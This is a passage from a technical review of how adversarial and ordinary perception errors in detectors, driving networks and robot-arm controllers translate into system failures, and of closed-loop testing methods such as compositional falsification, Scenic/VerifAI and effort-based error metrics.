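One attack on the YOLO v3 detector had an average success rate of 53%, but the misses were mostly at long range. The detector missed the sign in nearly every frame beyond 25 metres, in 13% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in none between 5 and 15 metres. The car needs 15 metres to stop at 30 miles per hour, so the tracker could confirm the sign before it was too late to brake.

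The attack accounts for little of the highest average success rate, 71.2%. That average is for the YOLO v2 detector, which never detects even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, and it counts every frame beyond that distance as a success for the attack. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated in the same way from the published detection rates, is 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

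The lowest average, 5.2%, is uninformative for another reason. Wang and colleagues used sign images from the attack's inventors but possibly a different version of the detector, and the attack hardly worked. The average therefore can't show whether the rest of the car would have compensated for the detector's errors.

### Attacks that take braking into account

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for stopping. This critical range runs from the car's braking distance to the farthest point where the detector can find an ordinary sign. The table compares violations out of ten runs for the original and redesigned attacks.

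| Detector | Misses, all distances | Misses, critical range | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0 → 10 | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0 → 4 | 0 → 10 | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0 → 1 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 10 |

The average miss rate rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while the violation rate rose by about 70. The single violation at 25 miles per hour with YOLO v5 required a further change to the attack, because the detector still found the sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

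Wang and colleagues left the three cells blank because they included only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. That is hard to reconcile with their first table, which lists no violations by unattacked cars at any speed. The original result of zero is therefore doubtful for those three combinations.

Each cell is also based on few runs. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The program drops each detection independently, whereas misses on a real road may come in clusters, which make the tracker more likely to lose the sign.

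The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Stopping distances of 15 metres at 30 miles per hour and 20 metres at 35 imply a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, which Wang and colleagues treat as the car's maximum. At their figure for safe braking, 3.4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 36 metres to stop. At that distance, the original attack on YOLO v5 hides the sign in nearly every frame.

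A separate test at 35 miles per hour combined both braking rates with three tracker settings. With hard braking, the original YOLO v5 attack caused no violations. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs under the tracker settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and in 50% under those of Autoware, an open-source system. The redesigned attack caused violations in about 98% of runs across all the settings. The claim that published attacks "cause no violations" therefore holds only under certain assumptions about the car.

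An attack can also fail at higher speeds. Shen and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had earlier tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at 10 to 30 miles per hour, under three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. Two of the attacks never caused a violation. The third hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but caused violations only at 10 miles per hour.

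At higher speeds, the tracker registered the sign from farther away and kept it in memory until the car stopped. At 10 miles per hour, the car takes more than two seconds to cover the last 10 metres, long enough for the tracker to delete the sign. Attacks that work close to the sign are therefore more dangerous to a slow car. A fast car has to start braking sooner, so long-range attacks are more dangerous to it.

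Shen and colleagues compared detection results from 20 real drives with results from the simulator and found an average correlation of 0.75, which supports the simulated detections but not the simulated braking. Wang and colleagues leave commercial systems such as Tesla's to later work. Their test car combined a generic tracker with Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A commercial car may remember signs for longer or check them against a map, so neither the zeros nor the high violation rates apply directly to it.

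### Pedestrians

The same team's pedestrian experiment shows that an attack designed only against a detector can also succeed against the whole car. The researchers took a published T-shirt pattern that hides people from detectors, placed it digitally on a pedestrian in real video, and measured miss rates by distance as before. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average with the original shirt, and in 82% with a shirt redesigned for the critical range.

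At 25 miles per hour, the original shirt caused collisions in 20% of runs with YOLO v2 and in none with the other two detectors. At 35 miles per hour, it caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs. The shirt's results differ from those of the stop signs partly because the patterns work at different distances. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v5 missed the person in the original shirt in 37% of frames but missed the original altered stop sign in only 0.3%.

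With YOLO v5, the two shirts have almost the same average miss rate over all distances, 53% for the original and 56% for the redesigned one, but collisions rose from 7 in 30 runs with the original to 24 in 30 with the redesigned one. The redesigned shirt was less effective beyond 35 metres and much more effective between 10 and 20 metres, and only the second change affected the number of collisions. Unlike a plain average, a component score that weighted each miss by its consequences would distinguish the two shirts.

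### How often researchers test the whole system

Researchers rarely tested whole systems in the period that Shen and colleagues reviewed. Their survey covers 53 papers in 63 entries, since some papers appear more than once, for example under several components or under both attacks and defences. Of these entries, 74.6% involved only component tests, and 25.4% included some test of the whole system. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most popular topic, only 7.4% included a system test.

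Cost is only part of the explanation. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable test vehicle at about $250,000, but earlier reviews they cite found system-level tests in all the attack papers on drones and in 94% of those on speech recognition. The survey by Shen and colleagues ends in 2021 and focuses on leading conferences, so its percentages describe that body of work and not current practice.

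The missing tests could have changed conclusions in either direction. Both kinds of attack had high component scores, but the stop-sign attacks look much weaker in a moving car than those scores suggest, while the pedestrian attack turned out to be dangerous.

### Driving without a separate tracker

An end-to-end driving network has no separate tracker to keep a sign in memory while the camera misses it, but it can still have other protections. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems called end-to-end still contain structured intermediate stages, and some add safety filters. But they also note that a network trained on expert driving tends to make further errors once it strays into situations that were rare in its training data.

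In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images of two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a driving simulator and left their other sensors undisturbed. The simulator's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without disturbance, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.

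| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring one frame about twice a second, with ten clear frames in between, was enough to make Transfuser hit two vehicles, which reduced its score to 36. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the commands the network can give. However, the two systems differ in other ways, and the safety controller did not protect Interfuser when every frame was blurred.

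A low driving score doesn't always indicate danger. When severe electrical interference distorted every image, Transfuser's score fell to 0.26 because the car stopped making progress after a quarter of one percent of the route, but it committed no infractions. With blur in every frame, it completed 65% of the route but lost nearly all its points to infractions.

The experiment used one route of 1,130 metres, and some of its results seem due to chance. Interfuser ran out of time on the route with no disturbance, but with medium interference in every frame it finished and its score rose to 100. Small pixel changes in every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 23, but the same changes in every fourth frame reduced it to 1. A single collision multiplies the score by 0.65 or less, so measuring the effect of any one disturbance would require several runs on several routes.

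### Errors that build up in robot arms

Experiments on simulated robot arms provide more controlled evidence, because researchers can repeat the same task hundreds of times. The controllers are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output a short sequence of movements. They then repeat this process with new images. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

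In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) studied world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements. They changed each image by about 8 of 256 brightness levels per pixel, choosing the changes that shifted the planned movements most. On 40 LIBERO tasks with 20 trials each, one model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. The success rates of two others fell from about 98% to 61.5% and 66.1%.

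In a typical failure, the robot first reached for the right objects, but its movements gradually drifted, and it knocked things over and failed to grasp the second object. Li and colleagues measured how much the perturbation changed the planned movements at each decision and added up these differences over each run. The totals were much larger in failed runs than in successful ones.

The measurement supports gradual build-up but doesn't prove it. A sum of positive differences can only grow, even if the robot corrects each error before the next one occurs. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a robot that has already knocked something over may be in a situation where its network is more sensitive. Recording how far the arm and the objects were from their positions in an undisturbed run would test for build-up more directly.

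Random noise of the same size also lowered the success rates of the two strongest models from about 98% to 71.0% and 75.2%, so noise alone accounts for nearly three quarters of their losses under the optimised changes. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for the model that fell to 43.1%. On RoboTwin, another set of tasks, the optimised changes lowered success by only 7 to 18 points. Computing them also took several seconds or more per decision, which is feasible in a simulator but too slow for a moving robot.

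### What remains after the attack stops

If a robot fails while an attack is still running, the failure could come from the current error or from the situation that earlier errors created. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They placed an optimised patch in the camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot controller, and removed it after a set time. The controller then received clean images and had the same number of steps left as in an undisturbed run.

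The researchers compared the optimised patch with several kinds of ordinary disturbance. One was a patch with random content that covered the same part of the image. In two others, the controller saw clean images, but the researchers added random errors to its movements, matched in size to the errors the optimised patch caused. The direction of these errors either changed at each decision or stayed fixed for the whole run.

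The table shows how many runs on the longer LIBERO tasks still succeeded after the disturbance ended. Each block of movements lasts 0.4 seconds, and the count starts when the patch first has a sustained effect on the controller.

| Blocks before removal | Optimised patch | Fixed-direction errors | Changing-direction errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
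| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Removing the patch after two seconds rescued only about a third of the runs, while at least 87% were still recoverable after the comparable disturbances. The recovery rate was 51 percentage points lower than with the fixed-direction errors (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). A second set of tasks gave nearly the same result, 39.3% against 85.4%. The gap appeared in all ten of the longer tasks and in nine of the ten others, so a few unusually fragile tasks do not explain it.

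This is strong evidence that the size of a component's error doesn't determine its effect on the system, because the experiment held the size constant. In the three-step example, too, perturbations of equal size had different outcomes depending on their signs. Wu and colleagues could not identify what made the patch's errors so harmful. The patch's successive errors pointed in similar directions, but so did those in the fixed-direction runs, from which the robot usually recovered. The harmful direction probably depends on the state of the task, such as where the gripper is relative to an object.

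No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because it reached its step limit, so the failures were not irreversible in the usual sense. Some runs might have succeeded with more time. The study covers only simulated tasks and one family of patches. It counts only runs in which every version had a usable state at the moment of comparison, which was 69 of 100 in the last row.

The standard LIBERO snapshot, used to restore a simulation to an earlier moment, omits the gripper's internal command and some details of the scene, so two runs from the same snapshot could diverge. Wu and colleagues added the missing information and checked that each restored run reproduced the original movements exactly. Without that check, restoration errors could have caused part of the apparent loss.

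A modified controller, trained to cope with the patch while it was still visible, raised success on the longer tasks from 7.7% to 47.4% if it took over after one block, but only to 20.5% if it took over after five. Two other training methods that used attacked images gave similar results, and the delay mattered much more than the choice of method. A monitor that detects every attack could therefore still act too late.

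### Ordinary disturbances and delay

The errors can also come from ordinary disturbances. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot controllers under 22 of these, including blurred images, misspelt instructions, noisy joint sensors and late commands. They applied each disturbance at three strengths to 40 tasks, with five starting conditions per task. Each controller therefore completed 13,200 disturbed runs, as well as 200 clean ones.

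| Controller | Clean success | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% |

AVA-VLA is slightly ahead of CogACT in the clean test but almost nine points behind with disturbances. The change of ranking that Chen and colleagues report is modest, because the best two controllers and the worst two keep their places. The one-point difference in the clean test is also only two runs in 200, so that test did not clearly separate the two controllers.

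Results for individual disturbances differ more than the averages do. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its clean success rate, while the most resistant controller kept 69%. OpenVLA-OFT almost never succeeded when irrelevant clauses were added to the instruction, although it kept about two thirds of its clean success rate under other changes of wording. A test that left out motion blur or irrelevant clauses could miss these weaknesses.

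When commands arrived five steps late, every controller's success rate fell to between 15.7% and 44.5% of its clean rate. Wu and colleagues' experiments ran at 20 commands a second, so five steps is a quarter of a second. Testing the network alone would not reveal this problem, because its output for a given image is the same with or without the delay.

Losing commands did less harm than delaying them. When up to a fifth of commands were replaced by no movement, the controllers kept 70% of their clean success rate, averaged over the three strengths, compared with 48% for delays of one to five steps. After a lost command, a controller observes that the arm hasn't moved and can send another. With a delay, each correction is based on a state that has already changed, as in the one-number system that became unstable when its observations arrived one step late.

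### Scores from recorded drives

Developers of driving systems often use an open-loop test, in which the network proposes a path for a recorded scene but doesn't drive it. The simplest score is displacement error, the distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven driving systems, open-loop displacement error did not correlate significantly with the closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73, but the second-lowest driving score, 38. Hydra-NeXt had a higher error, 0.92, and the best driving score, 66. This agrees with Codevilla and colleagues' earlier finding about prediction error.

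A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, matched closed-loop results much better. It checks whether the proposed path would hit something or leave the drivable area, and also rewards progress, comfort and time to spare before a possible collision. For eight systems, its rank correlation with the driving score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both scores put the systems in the same order.

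With only eight systems, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.5 to 0.98. The same system's driving score also varies by about five points between runs, enough to swap some neighbouring systems in the ranking. The systems differ in their sensors, network designs and training data, and newer systems may be better at both tests. The result therefore supports using the open-loop score to choose candidates for simulation, but it doesn't show that a small improvement in one system's open-loop score will make it drive better.

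Some parts of the score predict driving much better than others. Progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. One reason is that all eight systems avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of the open-loop scenes, which leaves little room to rank them. Another is that the driving score rewards distance covered, so a correlation of 0.90 with it does not imply an equally strong correlation with safety.

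SafeDrive had the best open-loop results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth of eight in the simulator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules for these eight systems, and each route is allowed more time. They also suggest that small errors build up over a long drive, which a test of a single four-second path can't measure, but their data can't confirm this suggestion.

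### When errors are absorbed and when they compound

Whether a system can tolerate an error depends partly on how much time it has left to respond. The stop-sign car can miss the sign in many frames and still stop in time, because a few consecutive detections before the braking point are enough to register it. At higher speed or with gentler braking, the car must start braking farther from the sign, so misses that were harmless can cause a violation even though the detector performs the same at each distance.

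A run can also fail because the system recovers too slowly from an error. Suppose an attack pushes the one-number system to a deviation of 1 and then stops. With a gain of 0.6, the deviation halves at each step and falls below 0.01 after seven steps. If the task requires that within five steps, the run fails, even though the loop is stable and the attack is over. The robots that ran out of steps after Wu and colleagues removed the patch may have failed this way.

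Errors compound when they move the system into states where the controller corrects less well. A controller may halve each deviation near its usual states but enlarge deviations farther away, where it has little training data. Two errors of equal size can therefore have opposite outcomes if only one takes the robot outside the familiar region. This would explain why the optimised patch did lasting harm when random errors of the same size usually did not, but none of these experiments measured where the familiar region ends.

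A tracker that remembers a sign protects the car against a short run of missed detections, but the attack by Jia and colleagues used the same kind of memory to make a false position persist. End-to-end driving networks and robot policies have no separate tracker, and the experiments on them found large losses. No experiment has added a tracker to one of these systems, or removed it from the stop-sign car, while keeping everything else the same. It is still unknown how much of the difference comes from the tracker and how much comes from the tasks and the size of the disturbances.

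## Using system requirements to direct component tests

The redesigned stop-sign attacks worked because the researchers first calculated the distances at which a missed sign would make the car cross the stop line. Ordinary component tests can begin with the same kind of calculation. If engineers know when the system depends on its network, they can look for errors under those conditions and ignore errors that don't affect the system's behavior.

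### Compositional falsification

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) divides the search between a tool that tests the control loop and one that tests the network. Its example is an automatic emergency braking system in a simulated car approaching a stationary one. Within 30 metres, radar measures the distance. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier that predicts whether a car is ahead. A positive prediction puts the system into a warning mode, and the system brakes by itself if the driver doesn't react. The requirement is that the distance to the other car always stay above zero.

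The tester chooses an initial speed of up to 40 miles per hour, an initial distance of up to 60 metres and the camera picture. Speed and distance are easy to search. But a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and the count of possible pictures has more than four million digits. The method therefore leaves the pictures out at first:

1. Run the loop with an idealised classifier that is always correct, so that only speed and distance vary. The falsification tool Breach samples combinations and records the set $U^+$ that meets the requirement. The other combinations end in a collision even with perfect perception, so they are already counterexamples, and a better network would not remove them.
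2. Run the loop again with a classifier that is always wrong and never reports the car. Record the set $U^-$ that still meets the requirement.
3. Take the difference $U^+ \setminus U^-$, which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty. These combinations are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with useless perception.
4. Within that region, search for pictures that the real network misclassifies.
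5. Replay those pictures in the loop with the real network, and compute the robustness value.

The pictures in step 4 show a car on a desert road and vary in only three ways: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The researchers ran AlexNet, an image classifier, on 1,000 pictures spread evenly across these variations, and interpolated between the results to predict which other pictures it would get wrong. On 300 new pictures, the prediction differed from AlexNet's actual output about 9% of the time. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and to recognise cars that were clearly in one lane. Distance links the two searches, because the car's distance in the picture has to match the initial distance in the braking model.

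| Initial speed and distance | AlexNet's answer | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | misses the car | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | misses the car | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m, obstacle moved to the right | recognises the car | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | misses the car | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m, obstacle moved to the left | recognises the car | 12.41 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | misses the car | 7.67 |
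| 28 mph, 50 m | misses the car | 9.93 |

For this requirement, the robustness value is the smallest distance to the other car. The negative values are large because the model lets the simulated car drive through the other car. When the classifier failed to detect the other car from 45 metres, the error was harmless at 25 miles per hour but caused a collision at 27.

Some classifier errors have no effect on the system as a whole. Inception-v3, a second classifier, missed one car in a cluster of pictures that it otherwise classified correctly. The error made no difference because the car was less than 5 metres away, where the braking system uses radar. A component test would still record it as a rare failure worth studying.

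### What the idealised classifiers leave out

Each idealised classifier behaves the same way for the whole run. If the always-wrong classifier is not the worst possible one, comparing the two can miss conditions in which perception matters. The always-wrong classifier is plausibly the worst when each missed detection only delays braking, because missing the car in every frame delays braking the most.

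It is false when the timing of errors matters. In the three-step example with a gain of 1.6, the state stays within its limit with accurate observations and also with a constant error of 0.1 in either direction. The region of uncertainty would be empty, yet errors of the same size that alternate in sign break the requirement. A braking system could have the same weakness if a flickering detection made it switch repeatedly between modes, or if a tracker turned a brief error into a lasting false position. A tester could add idealised classifiers with other error patterns, but a run of $n$ frames has $2^n$ patterns of right and wrong answers.

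The picture search is also limited. It covers one background and three kinds of variation, so it can't find an error that depends on rain or an unusual vehicle. It treats the detector's output as a yes-or-no answer, but a detector can also report a car in the wrong place. The main example pairs each starting condition with a single picture, although a real camera records several pictures a second.

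Dreossi and colleagues dealt with the last problem in a second experiment. A driving simulator sent a stream of camera images to a network that detected cows on the road. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the strength of red in the image, and found a cluster of errors and one isolated error. When they simulated misclassified scenes, most ended in a collision. The experiment skipped the idealised runs, so it tested only the picture search part of the method.

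The tool *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides a braking system into parts to bound how often it fails. A simulated car measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a neural network, then uses the median of the three measurements. Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the network outputs. The tester can then run every simulation under the remaining conditions. With the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger probabilistic guarantee than testing the whole car as one unit.

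A car can also compute where perception matters as it drives. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that adds hypothetical objects to the scene, checks how the planner would respond and uses the result to decide where to run the object detector. In simulation, it drove 155 routes that required braking, each three times with different traffic. It braked hard without need less often than the other perception systems tested. The experiment measured only braking, and no route required steering around anyone.

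### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

A program generates each desert-road picture from three numbers that a person can interpret. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) built *VerifAI*, a general toolkit based on this idea. It chooses values for such scene parameters, a simulator runs the whole system, and a monitor computes the robustness value, which can guide the choice of the next scene. Its search methods, which other falsification tools also use, include random sampling and Bayesian optimisation. The network runs inside the simulation, so the tester doesn't need its weights.

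In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 metres from them. VerifAI could vary the positions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

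Testers can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. A few lines can put one car on the centre line of a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it, and exclude any scene that breaks a stated condition. *Scenic* (2020) reports industrial uses on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and the Apollo driving software. Early programs for VerifAI mainly set up the start of a scene, but *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) added support for road users who react to one another during the run.

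The fullest reported case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a conventional controller does the steering. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) varied six parameters: the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

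In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. Random sampling is enough to find failures this common, but plotting the robustness value against each scene parameter helped to explain them. The plots showed poor results in the early morning and near a point 1,450 metres down the runway, where a second runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. Results were also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which appears in the image shortly after noon. When they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off, the erratic results disappeared.

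They also reran the counterexamples with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Compositional falsification does a similar run with an always-correct component, but before the search instead of after it. Every rerun met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all these failures, and the researchers then retrained the network.

The percentages depend on the distribution that the researchers wrote into the program. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line throughout, so a test that includes starts 8 metres away does not estimate the success rate in ordinary use. The search also can't find a failure that depends on something outside the six parameters. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorts scene parameters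 for driving into five layers: the road, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, other road users, and weather and light. A tester can use these layers to check what a search has left out.

Testers can rebuild a scene outside the simulator if its parameters are physical quantities. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car running Apollo as it turned right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They counted a scene as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated scenes. They staged two of the unsafe scenes on a test track with a dummy. Five of the eight runs were also unsafe, and one ended in a collision. Of 15 track runs based on scenes that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe.

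The researchers then replayed the track data to find the likely causes. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Of the other five unsafe runs, they attributed one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk and four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and driving on. Testing the perception network alone would have missed those five.

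### Weighting errors by the manoeuvre they require

Average precision, the standard score for object detectors, combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports. It doesn't depend on where an object is, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each error by the manoeuvre it would require.

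Suppose that an object ahead moves at a constant speed. Let $R$ be its distance, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing in on it and $t_r$ the car's reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. The steady braking needed to avoid a collision is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_r)}.$$

At 30 miles per hour, a stationary car 40 metres away requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the detector still misses it at 20 metres, the figure is 5.6. Three scores build on this calculation:

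- Maximum deceleration rate, for a missed object, is the hardest braking required at any moment while the detector misses it. The calculation also allows for the object's own acceleration.
- False speed reduction, for a phantom object, is the average braking required multiplied by the time for which the phantom persists.
- Lateral evasion acceleration, for either kind of error, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. It equals $2|\Delta y|/T^2$, where $\Delta y$ is the sideways distance that the car must gain and $T$ is the time left after it reacts.

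In one recorded drive, a phantom object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required braking harder than 1.6 metres per second squared, but the false speed reduction added up to 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. In another drive, a detector missed a real car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, and the required braking peaked at a moderate 2.4 metres per second squared.

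The next table compares three perception systems on cars in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each phantom or missed car counts once, however long the error lasts.

| System | Phantoms | Total false speed reduction (m/s) | Missed cars | Total of maximum deceleration rates (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
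| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

CenterPoint produces more false reports than AB3DMOT but would cause a third less unnecessary braking. Precision can't show this because it depends on the number of false reports. For missed cars, the new score ranks the three systems in the same order as a simple count, so it adds little to the comparison.

Across all the systems and both datasets in the study, between 65% and 93% of errors were below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. The remaining share overestimates the danger. Before scoring an error, the method checks whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds, but it ignores lanes and flags 98% of missed objects as possible collisions. As a result, about 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes that counted as critical for braking were not in the car's path. A stricter check flagged only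 2% of missed objects, but it could overlook collisions that follow from a later change of course.

Open-loop scores also leave out replanning. The largest false speed reduction for a single phantom was 200 metres per second, far more than the car's actual speed could have been. The total is so large because the calculation adds up the braking demanded in every frame, while the recorded car never slowed down for the phantom. A self-driving car that detected the phantom would slow down, so the next frame would demand less braking. For a missed object, replanning can make the score too high or too low. A car that is already slowing for a traffic light needs less extra braking than the score indicates, while a car that speeds up because it detects nothing ahead needs more. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find failures to examine, not to replace closed-loop tests.

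Other recent scores use simpler rules. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) scores only visible objects that affect the planned path, and penalizes placing an object too far away more than placing it too near. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors about objects and errors about lanes in one score.

Weighting detection errors by their consequences doesn't always make a metric better at predicting driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car. Average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. A score that compared the path planned from the detector's output with the path planned from the true objects did worse, at 0.78 and 0.77. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation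 with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because this weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

With 16 detectors, the difference between 0.78 and 0.81 means little, though the gap for collisions is larger. The detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training, and all were tested with the same planner. A different planner might depend on different objects. Aich and colleagues found that weighting a driving network's errors by its uncertainty raised their correlation with simulated driving by 13%. Kaul and colleagues report no comparison with closed-loop driving, so it is unknown whether their scores predict collisions better than average precision does.

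### From a bound on the network to a bound on the system

In *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2020) prove limits on the state of a control loop whose observations may be wrong by a bounded amount at every step, indefinitely. Small-gain conditions can also give such limits, but they describe the network only by how steeply its output can change with its input. The new method starts from a static certificate, a verifier's proof that the network's output stays in one range whenever its input stays in another. It uses the certificate to construct an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop can't leave once inside.

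The one-number system shows how the proof works. Let the observation be $y_t = x_t + \delta_t$ with errors of at most 0.1, and replace the proportional rule with the nonlinear controller

$$u_t = -y_t + r(y_t), \qquad r(y) = 0.2\sin(5y).$$

The loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.1\,x_t - \delta_t + r(y_t)$. If a certificate shows that $|r(y)| \le \bar r$ for all observations in some range, then a run that starts at zero satisfies

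$$|x_t| \le \frac{0.1+\bar r}{0.9}, \qquad |y_t| \le \frac{0.1+\bar r}{0.9} + 0.1,$$

as long as the observations stay in that range. The argument is circular until the second bound fits inside the assumed range. The algorithm starts with a range of zero, where $\bar r = 0$, and finds that observations could reach 0.21. For that range the certificate gives $\bar r = 0.17$, and observations could reach 0.40. For 0.40 it gives $\bar r = 0.2$, and they could reach 0.43. The sine term can't exceed 0.2, so the next round gives 0.43 again and the proof is complete. No observation can be the first to leave the range, and the state stays within 0.34 of zero.

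The small-gain condition fails on this loop, since the slope of $r$ at zero is 1 and the product of the two gains is 1.11. The loop is unstable near zero because the sine term cancels the correction there. Small deviations grow by a tenth at each step, but they can't grow beyond 0.34. The method proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it returns to zero.

For a real network, a verification program supplies $\bar r$. The algorithm treats errors in the plant model as another bounded input. If the bounds exceed the engineer's limits before they settle, the algorithm stops, but this does not show that the loop is unsafe.

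On the cart and pole, this method certified measurement errors of up to 0.074 degrees, about five times the limit from the Lipschitz condition, for a requirement that the pole stay within 0.7 degrees of upright. To measure how conservative the certificate is, Wang and colleagues compared it with their attack that exploits the loop's natural oscillation. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the two nearly coincide, so the bound is almost exact. For errors of 0.07 degrees, the certificate guarantees only that the pole stays within 0.7 degrees of upright, while the attack tilted it 0.44 degrees. The true worst case is between these figures, because the attack ignores the nonlinear part of the controller and may not be the strongest possible.

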